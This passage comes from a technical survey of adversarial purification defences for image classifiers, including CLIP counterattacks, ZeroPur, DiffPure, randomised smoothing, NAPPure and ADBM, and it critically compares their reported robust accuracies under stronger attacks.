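If p is positive, the first part ranks the classes in the same order as CLIP did before purification. The second part gives higher scores to classes whose descriptions resemble the blank phrase, whatever the photograph shows. If the attacker has moved a from "cat" to "dog", b contains no information that could be used to tell that the animal was a cat.

In practice, the purifier did even less than this. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 30 on vectors of length 1, so the gradient almost entirely determined each new direction. After one step the embedding points along b − c × a, and the gradient there is c × a, which points in the original direction if c is positive. Because ten is even, ten steps bring the embedding back close to where it began. Zhang and colleagues say this oscillation is why standard accuracy stayed so high.

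### Counterattacks on CLIP

Another way to use CLIP's training against an attack is to attack the image again. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that adversarial images are oddly stable. A small amount of random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. Their purifier adds noise and measures the movement. If the embedding moves by less than 20% of its length, the purifier looks for a change of up to 4/255 that pushes it as far as possible from its current position:

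maximise over δ: ‖f(x′ + δ) − f(x′)‖.

This approach needs no label or generator. It assumes that pushing a misplaced embedding away will move it somewhere better, and whether that holds depends on how training arranged CLIP's embeddings.

Averaged over sixteen datasets, the counterattack raised CLIP's accuracy under a ten-step attack at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17%, while standard accuracy fell only from 61.51% to 59.75%. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples did worse on both measures, and one well-known version scored 26.54% under attack and 40.25% on standard accuracy. But the attacker knew only the network's weights. The fine-tuned network has no purifier, so it faced an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence, while the counterattack did not. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker who knew about the counterattack could proceed but report no results for such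 an attack.

Later results suggest the defence is fragile even against uninformed attackers. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) reports 78.8% accuracy on a dataset of everyday objects under a single attack step with a small budget, and 26.3% under 100 steps at 4/255. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.0% to 0.6% accuracy on four groups of datasets under a 50-step version of AutoAttack at 4/255.

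Papers in this area usually test against an uninformed attacker. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls this the standard setting and defends it as realistic, because CLIP's weights are public and an attacker may not know what an installer has added. The threat model is legitimate, but it can produce accuracy figures that cannot be worst cases. On CIFAR-10, the defence in *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) has 74.30% accuracy at 1/255 and 84.51% at 16/255. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The measured accuracy probably rises because the defence recognises larger perturbations more easily, and an informed attacker would not use them.

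### Three uses of labels

Labels can enter these defences at different points, and each has its own cost.

Labelled data most often enters a purification defence through the classifier's training. ZeroPur uses no labels during purification, but every gradient it follows passes through classifier weights learned from labelled data. Deploying it requires access to the classifier's internals but no new data.

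Developers can also train the classifier on an auxiliary task that will later guide the purifier. SOAP, the 2021 method of Shi and colleagues, does this with tasks such as predicting an image's rotation. Because the network learns the task jointly with classification, an installer who already has a trained classifier must retrain it on the original labelled images or similar ones. It is unclear whether this improves robustness much. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues list 68.56% robust accuracy for SOAP and 68.60% for ZeroPur, though the doubts about how their attacks were computed also apply to this comparison.

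A purifier can also use class predictions directly to guide its changes to the image. The true label would be the ideal guide, but it is unknown, so these methods rely on the classifier's predictions. Anti-adversary changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its current top class, which is the wrong class if the attack has already succeeded. Hedge Defense raises the classifier's error on all classes at once, so it doesn't have to choose one. Its developers found that the error changes more gently around the true class, so its error should rise least. This works best when the classifier is already robust, and *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) lists the reliance on supervised information or an adversarially trained network as a limitation. In Xing and colleagues' test on plain CLIP at 1/255, Anti-adversary averaged 12.01% and Hedge Defense 13.81%.

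Zhang and colleagues also tried predicted labels in CLIPure. They applied the guidance only in the last five of the ten steps, hoping the prediction would be more reliable by then. Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by 2.2 points for CLIPure-Diff and 0.5 for CLIPure-Cos. They measured both gains with the broken attack on 256 images, so the gains are not evidence that the guidance helps.

### Is the classifier's information free?

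A deployed classifier has already been trained on labelled data, so it seems odd to count that data against ZeroPur, which collects no data and trains nothing. ZeroPur adds a few dozen lines of code, rather than the second large network, with its own training images, that a diffusion purifier adds.

This argument is largely right about the resources required. By the time an installer holds the weights of a finished classifier, the labelling has already been done. The advantage is larger with CLIP, because the installer may have no labels at all. Kim and Um point out that adversarial fine-tuning needs labelled data for the task, which a purifier built on CLIP's existing features does not need.

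However, an installer can do without labels only if the classifier already contains the information the defence needs. ZeroPur's best CIFAR-10 results required a classifier trained with colour changes, so an installer whose classifier lacks that training would need labels to get them. An installer who reaches the classifier through an online service, and sees only its answers, cannot use ZeroPur but could still use JPEG compression. ZeroPur also takes computing time, since each of its 60 steps runs the classifier forwards and backwards. On one professional graphics card, it processed about 30 CIFAR-10 images a second with ResNet-18 and two ImageNet images a second with ResNet-50.

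A more basic problem is that the classifier's information is not independent of the attack. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks learn fragile features because these help predict the labels, and an attacker can then reverse those features. A purifier that measures its progress with the same network's features has no independent way to tell an ear from an invisible texture. The blur adds a little outside knowledge, that coarse structure is more trustworthy, and the colour changes in training add some more. This may be why ZeroPur's accuracy depends so heavily on both. An attacker can also fool a separately trained generator, but must then find a perturbation that works against two networks with different training.

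The classifier's labelled data still matters when comparing defences, even though the defender already has it. If ZeroPur and the tensor-network purifier of Lin and colleagues protect the same classifier, both systems contain the same labelled data, but only ZeroPur's purifier changes when the classifier does. A clinic with only a few hundred labelled scans, for example, will have a classifier that has learned poor features, and ZeroPur would have to purify with those. A filter, or a generator trained on thousands of unlabelled scans, would not depend on them.

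## Pretrained generators as a prior

A pretrained generator can supply knowledge of images that a classifier lacks, because developers can train it on far more images than anyone has labelled. Model-free purifiers do without this knowledge. How much robustness they lose as a result depends on how much of a diffusion purifier's robustness comes from what its generator has learned. Tests since 2023 suggest that this share is smaller than the first results implied.

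### From PixelDefend to DiffPure

Two defences from 2018 established the use of pretrained generators as priors. PixelDefend used an autoregressive generator, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and changed the input slightly to make it more probable under that generator. Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network, which turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The defence searched for the list whose image came closest to the input, then gave that image to the classifier.

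Neither kind of generator held up well when Nie and colleagues compared purifiers using BPDA with averaging over random draws. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend had 95% standard accuracy but only 9% robust accuracy. On photographs of celebrities' faces, where the classifier had to detect eyeglasses, the results were:

| Generator | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.43% | 0.00% |
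| Adversarial network, with a search for the best match | 97.76% | 10.80% |
| Adversarial network, with a second network proposing the match | 93.95% | 75.00% |
| Diffusion model | 93.77% | 90.63% |

The purifiers with the highest standard accuracy had the lowest robust accuracy, probably because a generator that can reproduce almost any face in detail can also reproduce the perturbation, as the tensor ring did on CIFAR-10.

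But the test probably overstated the diffusion model's robustness. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA's identity approximation works fairly well for blurs and JPEG, which leave a clean image almost unchanged, but badly for diffusion purifiers, which alter clean images substantially.

### How DiffPure works

DiffPure, the purifier that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, has four steps:

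1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 and 1. The best choice depends on the size of the attack.
2. Fade the input slightly and add Gaussian noise.
3. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t* back to 0. Each small step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

The formula for the second step is

x(t*) = √α × x′ + √(1 − α) × ε,

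where ε is fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 at t* = 0 to almost 0 at t* = 1. In the third step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which an image at the current noise level becomes more probable fastest. The score contains everything the generator has learned about images.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.9, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast. The added noise has a typical size of about 41 steps on the 0–255 scale, five times the attacker's budget of eight.

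The noise is meant to make clean and attacked images hard to tell apart. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to level t, and q_t that of attacked images. Nie and colleagues proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p_t and q_t, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, shrinks as t grows unless the two are already identical. For a single image, this is because noise turns the clean image and its attacked copy into two clouds of possible images. As α falls, the centres of the clouds move closer together and the clouds widen.

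The theorem does not specify how much the clouds overlap at the chosen t*. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that PGD attacks at 8/255 produced perturbations with a typical ℓ2 length of about 1.08. At DiffPure's noise level, a test given both the clean image and the perturbation could still tell whether a noisy copy came from the clean or the perturbed image more than 99.9% of the time. A purifier has neither, so its task is much harder. But the noise alone clearly does not erase the perturbation, and the outcome depends on what the reverse process does with it.

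Too much noise destroys the content as well. Nie and colleagues bounded the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x, with high probability, by

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) × C₁ + γ × C₂.

Here γ grows with t*, C₁ depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen confidence, and C₂ reflects the largest score the network produces. The last two terms grow with the noise. The first term equals the full size of the attack at every noise level, so the bound cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. In their experiments, standard accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

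Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate the damage with data clustered around 1 and −1. Noise can carry a sample from the first cluster past the midpoint, and the reverse process then takes it to the second, producing a typical sample of the wrong class. Their method steers the output into a ring around the original image, far enough away to avoid the adversarial region but close enough to keep the content. This allowed them to use more noise, and they report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) instead sets the noise level for each image using the size of the score.

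### How the robustness figures fell

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Storing every purification step would have taken too much memory, so they computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that the adjoint method is exact in theory but depends in practice on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that the attack can compute gradients through it directly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, then attacked the full process by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them. The budget was 8/255 in every test:

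| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (Nie and colleagues) | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack, direct or surrogate gradients (Lee and Kim) | 63.60% |
| PGD, direct or surrogate gradients (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% |
| The same kind of PGD test, rerun by Li and colleagues | 51.13% |
| PGD, gradients through the full process (Li and colleagues) | 45.83% |

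The two results for Lee and Kim's test differ by about four points, so implementation details matter. The lowest figure looks fairly stable for this type of attack. It was 45.64% when Li and colleagues doubled the number of random draws and 46.16% with twice as many attack steps. Other diffusion purifiers lost more. One that uses the input to guide the reverse process fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's test.

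All these tests purify each finished adversarial example once. An attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly, and every submission gets fresh noise. If the system mislabels an attacked image 10% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticised single-run tests for underestimating this risk.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also reports errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks. One library rounded the time steps in a way that earlier code probably overlooked, so the attack could compute gradients at slightly different steps from those the purifier had used. After correcting such errors and counting an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed, the paper reports robust accuracy below 17.19%. The relevance of this figure depends on whether an attacker can keep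 trying. A login system can block a user after a few failures, but a spam filter usually cannot stop a sender from trying again. The paper recommends purifying several copies of the input and taking a majority vote, which restored some robustness against norm-bounded attacks but multiplies the running time.

### How much comes from the learned images?

DiffPure combines learned knowledge about images with a lot of randomness, and both make it harder to attack. Nie and colleagues tested a version with the same network weights but no fresh noise in the reverse process. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the standard version. Since the weights were the same, the 31-point difference came from how the two versions ran the reverse process.

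Much of that difference came from a weak attack. In Li and colleagues' stronger test, the corresponding figures were 41.21% without fresh noise in the reverse process and 45.83% with it. Both versions still add random noise at the start, so neither test shows how much the learned images contribute on their own.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, removed the uncertainty by giving the attacker the actual random numbers. They used a smaller diffusion model within the DiffPure procedure and tested it on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. When the attacker did not know the random numbers, the attack averaged over ten draws:

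| Random numbers known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Those for the initial noise | 45.41% |
| Those for the reverse process | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Revealing the initial noise to the attacker lowered the defence's robustness by less than two points. The drop should have been much larger if the defence relied mainly on that noise to wash out the perturbation. A version with no fresh noise in the reverse process lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise, because its behaviour was then fully predictable.

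Liu and Wei independently used the same approach and obtained similar results. Their CIFAR-10 purifier had 71.9% robust accuracy under plain PGD, 59.3% when the attack averaged over random draws, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random numbers. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the random numbers lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, although that test used BPDA and 29.5% may still be too high.

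These low figures come from fixed-randomness tests, which measure the protection left when the purifier always turns the same input into the same output. That protection covers roughly a fifth of CIFAR-10 images, compared with none for an ordinary classifier. The figures don't describe a deployed system, because Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to keep a fresh random draw secret, which adds some protection. Liu, Liu and colleagues also let an attacker know 128 possible sets of random numbers and look for one perturbation that worked against all of them. It raised the classifier's error much less than a perturbation aimed at a single known set.

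The learned knowledge also helps indirectly, because it lets the defender add heavy random noise. Noise of 41 steps would badly confuse most ordinary classifiers, but a diffusion model can turn such a noisy picture back into one that they recognise. Robust accuracy also varies with the choice of generator. Under the same 20-step attack, Liu, Liu and colleagues measured 47.27% with their small model, 55.96% with DiffPure's larger one and 62.50% with a newer design called EDM. These purifiers also differ in how they run the reverse process, so better knowledge of images may not explain all of the gains. Training the small model further on clean images left its robust accuracy unchanged at 47.27%.

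### Purified images end up farther from the originals

Despite its name, DiffPure moved attacked images further from the clean originals in Liu and Wei's tests. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, purified them and measured their distance from the originals. The ℓ2 distance grew from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, which corresponds to a typical change of about 17 steps per colour value. The largest change to any value grew from 8 steps to about 81. Structural similarity (SSIM) fell from 0.965 to 0.796. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, with other attacks, and with random rather than adversarial perturbations.

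*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches a compatible conclusion by mapping how purifiers respond to small perturbations. Purification rarely reversed a perturbation and more often smoothed the response, so that different perturbations shifted it in the same direction.

If purified images are farther from the originals, the classifier must be getting them right for some other reason. Liu and Wei explain it by compression. They took many slightly different versions of one image and purified them with the same random numbers. The outputs clustered around a new point, some distance from the original image, and the typical radius of the group shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. With different random numbers for each version, the radius grew to 3.28. They define the compression rate of a purifier g for a perturbation η as

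‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖.

A rate of 0.2 means that an attacker who moves the input by five units moves the output by one. The classifier then gives the right answer if it labels g(x) correctly and is robust to this much smaller perturbation.

This account makes predictions. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the ordinary classifier tolerated on each purified clean image, then combined those measurements with the average compression rate for random perturbations. The table compares their predictions with the results of attacks that knew the random numbers:

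| Diffusion purifier | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added at the start and in the reverse process | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse process only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Noise added only at the start | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Many images have similar tolerances for compression, so a slight change in the compression rate pushes a large number of them over the limit.

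Under this explanation, any purifier, with or without a generator, would do as well if it compressed perturbations as strongly and kept clean images recognisable. Learned knowledge helps because it makes both possible at once. The explanation also provides a rough check on TNP, the tensor-network purifier, which shrinks perturbations of at most eight steps to about 2.4, a compression rate of at least 0.3. Diffusion purifiers with rates close to 0.3 kept only 9–11% accuracy in Liu and Wei's tests with fixed random numbers, while Lin and colleagues reported 55.27% for TNP. The comparison is loose, since one rate comes from random perturbations and the other from attacks, and the classifiers may differ, but it adds to the suspicion that the attack on TNP was weak.

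### Changes that resemble image content

A diffusion model does not compress all changes equally. Liu and Wei show why with a simplified case in which images follow a Gaussian distribution. Each reverse step of size h then multiplies a perturbation by

1 − h/v,

where v is how much natural images vary in the direction of the perturbation. Take h = 0.01. If images hardly vary in some direction, with v = 0.02, every step halves the perturbation, and after ten steps 0.1% of it remains. In a direction where images vary a lot, with v = 1, ten steps leave 90%. Measurements on real diffusion models followed the same pattern: they removed changes that natural images rarely show and largely preserved the rest.

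A pretrained generator corrects an image using only what it learned about which images are probable, so it has no basis for correcting a change from one probable image to another. An attacker who knows this can look for perturbations that resemble ordinary variation in photographs, such as gradual shifts in shading.

DiffBreak includes an attack of this kind, which changes many neighbouring pixels together to produce low-frequency perturbations that vary slowly across the image. Kassis and colleagues report that it reduced the accuracy of diffusion purifiers to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack limits its changes by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of the usual norm budgets, so this result is not directly comparable with the 46% for DiffPure at 8/255.

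Kassis and colleagues also argue that a gradient attack through a diffusion purifier steers the generator itself. The input affects every reverse step, so an attacker can choose among the paths the process might take by choosing the input, without altering the network's weights. The usual argument for diffusion purifiers is that their outputs come from the distribution of natural images. That would hold only if the network estimated the score correctly everywhere, including on inputs designed to exploit its errors. The proof by Kassis and colleagues removes this guarantee, but only experiments can show how much robustness an attack will destroy.

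*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* reports more favourable results, with diffusion purification handling distortions from low to high frequencies. Low-frequency perturbations therefore don't always survive purification. The DiffBreak attack is harder to remove because it searches for ones that do.

Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 as part of their tests of TARO. The basic version of TARO denoises the current image at a high and a low noise level. Call the results u_c, for coarse, and u_f, for fine. It then moves the image towards

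u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

and repeats. The coarse result should contain less of the perturbation, and the fine one more of the detail that the classifier needs. With γ = 1.5, the setting that worked best against ℓ∞ attacks in the basic version, the target overshoots the fine result.

| Purifier | Accuracy under the low-frequency attack |
|---|---|
| Single denoising step | 0.0% |
| DiffPure with an EDM generator | 0.0% |
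| AAOpt | 85.41% |
| TARO with a perturbation model | 90.10% |

AAOpt is an earlier defence by Wesego and Rooshenas. AAOpt and this version of TARO both include a model of perturbations trained on adversarial examples, so the table does not show what TARO's image prior achieves alone.

The 90.10% also needs confirmation. It comes from 64 images and three trials, and it is within about three points of this version's standard accuracy in other tests, so the attack had almost no effect. Either the defence is very strong or the attack had poor gradients. Results for the basic version of TARO give some reason for concern about the gradients, since its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 88.27% when the attack approximated the gradient with a single step but 71.09% when AutoAttack computed gradients through the whole optimisation. The version with the perturbation model did not show this drop, with corresponding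 figures of 86.91% and 87.50%.

Like JPEG and tensor networks, the frequency-domain hybrid of Pei and colleagues is vulnerable to low-frequency changes. At every reverse step, it replaces the amplitude of the low frequencies with that of the attacked image and keeps their phase close to the attacked image's, which would also restore a low-frequency perturbation.

Other hybrids combine diffusion with different priors. LoRID alternates several short rounds of noising and denoising with a low-rank tensor decomposition, so it assumes that images are approximately low-rank as well as typical of the diffusion model's training data. AMRM-Pure uses masked reconstruction, which adds information about how the parts of a photograph fit together. The masked autoencoder's poor result in Lin and colleagues' comparison suggests that masked reconstruction is not enough by itself.

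### Certificates that do not depend on the prior

Randomised smoothing uses noise in a way that allows a proof. It works as follows:

1. Make thousands of copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Denoise each copy and classify it.
3. Return the most common label.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser, followed by an ordinary classifier. DiffPure also adds noise and denoises, but it returns the label from a single run. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that averaging over many runs makes the outcome change smoothly with the input, whereas the outcome of a single run with one particular draw of noise may still change abruptly.

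The proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as a black box. Suppose that a noisy copy of x receives a certain label with probability p. An attacker who changes x by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. The probability of the same label is therefore still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. This stays above one half, and the label stays the same, as long as the ℓ2 length of δ is less than

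σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58, meaning that no smaller change can alter the answer. The radius falls to 0.13 if p is 0.70. In practice p is estimated from a finite number of runs, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

A better attack within the certified radius cannot weaken this guarantee, though it can lower a robust accuracy figure measured with earlier attacks. But the guarantee covers only small ℓ2 changes. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.25, the system would have to make fewer than one error in 100 billion runs. More noise extends the radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Kassis and colleagues consider the thousands of runs per image too much computation for practical use.

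The formula contains no term for what the denoiser has learned. A simple blur, a tensor network or a generator trained on the wrong images could replace the diffusion model without making any certificate less valid. A denoiser that turned every input into the same grey square would receive certificates of unlimited radius because the label would never change, though that label would usually be wrong. The prior affects only how often the system certifies the correct label at a useful radius, and a good generator increases this rate by making noisy copies recognisable.

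## Knowledge of the attack as a prior

A pretrained generator supplies only the assumption about images in Bayes' rule. A purifier also needs an assumption about perturbations, and developers who test a defence usually know which attack is coming. They can build four kinds of knowledge into it:

- Form: whether the attacker adds something to the colour values, or blurs, warps or covers the image.
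- Norm: which rule limits an additive change, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2.
- Size: how large the change may be.
- Examples: attacked images used to train the defence or choose its settings.

Adversarial examples usually also reveal the attack's form, norm and size, because whoever makes them has to choose all three. A real attacker discloses none of this, so a defence that relied on it in testing may do worse once deployed.

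### Size: how far ZeroPur may move a pixel

Liu and colleagues chose ZeroPur's limit on changes to each colour value, 1.25 times the attacker's budget, after trying six ratios on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Limit relative to the attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 | Attack of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.05% / 30.15% | 92.71% / 34.71% | 92.55% / 24.60% |
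| 0.75 | 89.95% / 70.20% | 92.48% / 65.87% | 92.56% / 45.18% |
| 1 | 88.64% / 74.88% | 92.54% / 70.27% | 92.28% / 53.11% |
| 1.25 | 87.57% / 73.48% | 92.56% / 69.62% | 92.27% / 54.77% |
| 1.5 | 87.61% / 70.71% | 92.43% / 67.60% | 91.86% / 54.72% |
| 2 | 87.31% / 66.56% | 92.35% / 65.96% | 91.39% / 54.35% |

An installer doesn't know the attacker's budget. Liu and colleagues reply that real attacks have to be small to escape notice, so the installer can set a generous limit. The 8/255 column supports them, since doubling the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers robust accuracy by only four points. But against an attack of 4/255, the same doubling lowers it by eight points.

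An installer also has to pick one limit in advance, not a ratio. Rearranging the robust accuracies by the actual limit gives a less comfortable picture:

| Fixed limit | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 | Attack of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 74.88% | 34.71% | Not tested |
| 8/255 | 66.56% | 70.27% | 24.60% |
| 16/255 | Not tested | 65.96% | 53.11% |

With a limit of 8/255, robust accuracy drops from 70% to 25% if the attacker doubles the budget. A limit of 16/255 avoids this, but nobody has reported how it performs against an attack of 4/255, for which it would be four times too large.

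Standard accuracy also falls in the 4/255 column, from 92.05% to 87.31%, which suggests that a generous limit damages clean images. However, standard accuracy involves no attack, so a limit of 8/255 should give the same figure in every column. It gives 87.31% in this column and about 92.5% in the other two. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some other setting may have changed along with the attack, which would be a further use of attack knowledge.

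### Size: how much noise DiffPure adds

DiffPure's equivalent setting is the noise level t*. Nie and colleagues chose different levels for different tests. The last column converts them to steps on the 0–255 scale, assuming the usual noise schedule:

| Test | t* | Typical size of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | 0.075 | 32 steps |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 | 0.1 | 41 steps |
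| CIFAR-10, three kinds of attack with one setting | 0.125 | 50 steps |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 | 0.15 | 59 steps |

The noise level depends on the images as well as the attack. ImageNet has the smaller ℓ∞ budget but gets more noise, perhaps because large photographs stay recognisable at higher noise levels.

Nie and colleagues also plotted robust accuracy against t* and found that the best level differed between attacks. In discussing this plot, they give the best level as 0.075 for ℓ∞ and 0.1 for ℓ2, the reverse of the levels in their main results. They probably swapped the two numbers by mistake, since in the same passage they infer that the ℓ2 attack needs the least noise because it perturbs images least.

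Another of their tests used BPDA to run an ℓ∞ attack on DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 81.40% at the ℓ∞ setting and 77.43% at the ℓ2 setting, while standard accuracy was 89.02% and 91.03%, respectively. BPDA overstates DiffPure's robustness, but the comparison suggests that tuning for the wrong norm lowers robust accuracy by a few points, far less than an undersized limit lowers ZeroPur's.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* sets the noise level separately for each image, which reduces the need to guess the attack's size. But it gives cleaner images less noise, so an attacker who knows the rule has a reason to make attacked images look clean.

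### Form: blurs, patches and warps

Shifting part of an image by one pixel hardly changes what a person sees, but next to a black-and-white edge it can change a colour value by all 255 steps. As an additive change, the shift is therefore very large, and a purifier that allows for changes of that size may turn the image into one of another class.

*NAPPure* therefore models the change itself. It writes the attacked image as x′ = T(x, s), where T is the type of change and s its settings, such as the weights of a blur, the content and position of a patch, or the distance each pixel has moved. The purifier searches for the x and s that minimise

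D(x) + λ₁φ(s) + λ₂‖x′ − T(x, s)‖².

To compute D(x), the method adds noise to x, removes it with a diffusion model and measures how far the result is from x. This distance should be small if x looks natural. The term φ(s) penalises strong changes, and the last term measures how closely applying the change to x reproduces the input. The search starts with x equal to the input and no change applied, then updates x and s in turn.

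This formula also reveals an assumption in some ordinary purifiers. For an additive change, T(x, s) = x + s. If every s is equally likely, φ is constant, and choosing s = x′ − x makes the last term zero for any x. Only D(x) is left, and it does not depend on the input x′. *NAPPure* uses this argument to show that an earlier purifier, which only makes the image more probable, is a special case. Such a purifier can stay close to its input only because it starts there and stops early, so choosing its number of steps involves an assumption about the attack's size.

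The main test used 512 German traffic signs from 43 classes. The additive attack had a budget of 24/255, three times the usual one for images of this size. Robust accuracies were:

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Warp | Additive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.42% | 13.67% | 1.56% | 3.12% | 18.94% |
| Adversarial training on the same type of attack | 61.72% | 19.92% | 19.72% | 47.85% | 37.30% |
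| DiffPure | 61.52% | 46.29% | 21.88% | 60.74% | 47.61% |
| NAPPure, given the type | 86.91% | 74.22% | 51.37% | 83.20% | 73.93% |
| NAPPure, not given the type | 76.17% | 57.23% | 37.37% | 66.40% | 59.29% |

The version in the last row applies all four types of change in sequence and learns how strongly to apply each. It isn't given the type the attacker used, but it assumes that the type is one of these four. Its average is 11.7 points above DiffPure's, compared with 26.3 points for the version given the type. More than half of NAPPure's lead therefore comes from being given the attack type. The share is larger on CIFAR-10, where the averages are 57.82% for DiffPure, 59.72% for NAPPure without the type and 68.55% with it.

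NAPPure also uses examples. For each experiment, its developers searched for the weights λ₁ and λ₂ that gave the highest accuracy on attacked validation images. For warped traffic signs, accuracy ranged from 4% to 57% across the pairs they tried, so a poor choice makes the defence useless. The supplement lists different settings for each type of attack:

| Attack on traffic signs | Steps | λ₁ | λ₂ |
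|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Blur | 500 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Warp | 500 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Patch | 500 | 0.01 | 5 |

According to the main text, all experiments used 500 steps, which contradicts the additive row. For patches, the number of steps also affects robust accuracy, which fell from 74.22% at 500 steps to 60.74% at 1,000.

NAPPure depends less on the exact size of the change. Against patches of 5 by 5, 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 pixels, its accuracy was 85.16%, 74.22% and 67.97%. Its developers say it works against blurs no wider than the one it assumes, but they report no test with a wider one.

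All of these figures may be too high. In the same paper, DiffPure has 79.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an additive attack of 8/255, while stronger tests have measured about 46%. The two versions of DiffPure use different generators, but a gap of 33 points suggests that the paper's attack was weak. *NAPPure* describes its attacks as white-box but does not explain how the attacks computed gradients through hundreds of purification steps.

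### Examples: training a purifier on attacks

Developers can also train the purifier on attacked images. AToP, a 2024 method, applies adversarial training to the purifier instead of the classifier. According to Li and colleagues, AToP's developers found that the method did not work for diffusion models.

Li and colleagues' own method, ADBM, was designed to fill that gap. It fine-tunes an existing diffusion model, repeating these steps 30,000 times:

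1. Take clean training images and draw a noise level and random noise for each.
2. With the noise held fixed, use three steps of PGD to find a perturbation δ of up to 8/255 that makes the classifier mislabel the denoised image.
3. Adjust the diffusion model so that it removes both the noise and δ.

An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the Gaussian noise z in a noisy image. ADBM learns to predict z + cδ, where δ is the adversarial perturbation and c shrinks to zero as the noise level falls, so the perturbation disappears gradually along with the noise. The classifier's weights don't change, but step 2 needs the classifier, labelled images and a chosen attack.

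Li and colleagues tested ADBM on CIFAR-10 with a large WideResNet. They included an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, in this case to 12. ADBM had seen only ℓ∞ perturbations in training:

| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier adversarially trained on ℓ∞ | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.06% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
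| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ examples added 5.5 points against ℓ∞ attacks and almost as much against ℓ1, though results varied by about two points between runs. Training on one norm can therefore improve a defence against another. The adversarially trained classifier was much better against the attack it was trained on and much worse against the other two. ADBM starts from a purifier that already resists all three attacks to some extent, which may be why its gains extend beyond ℓ∞.

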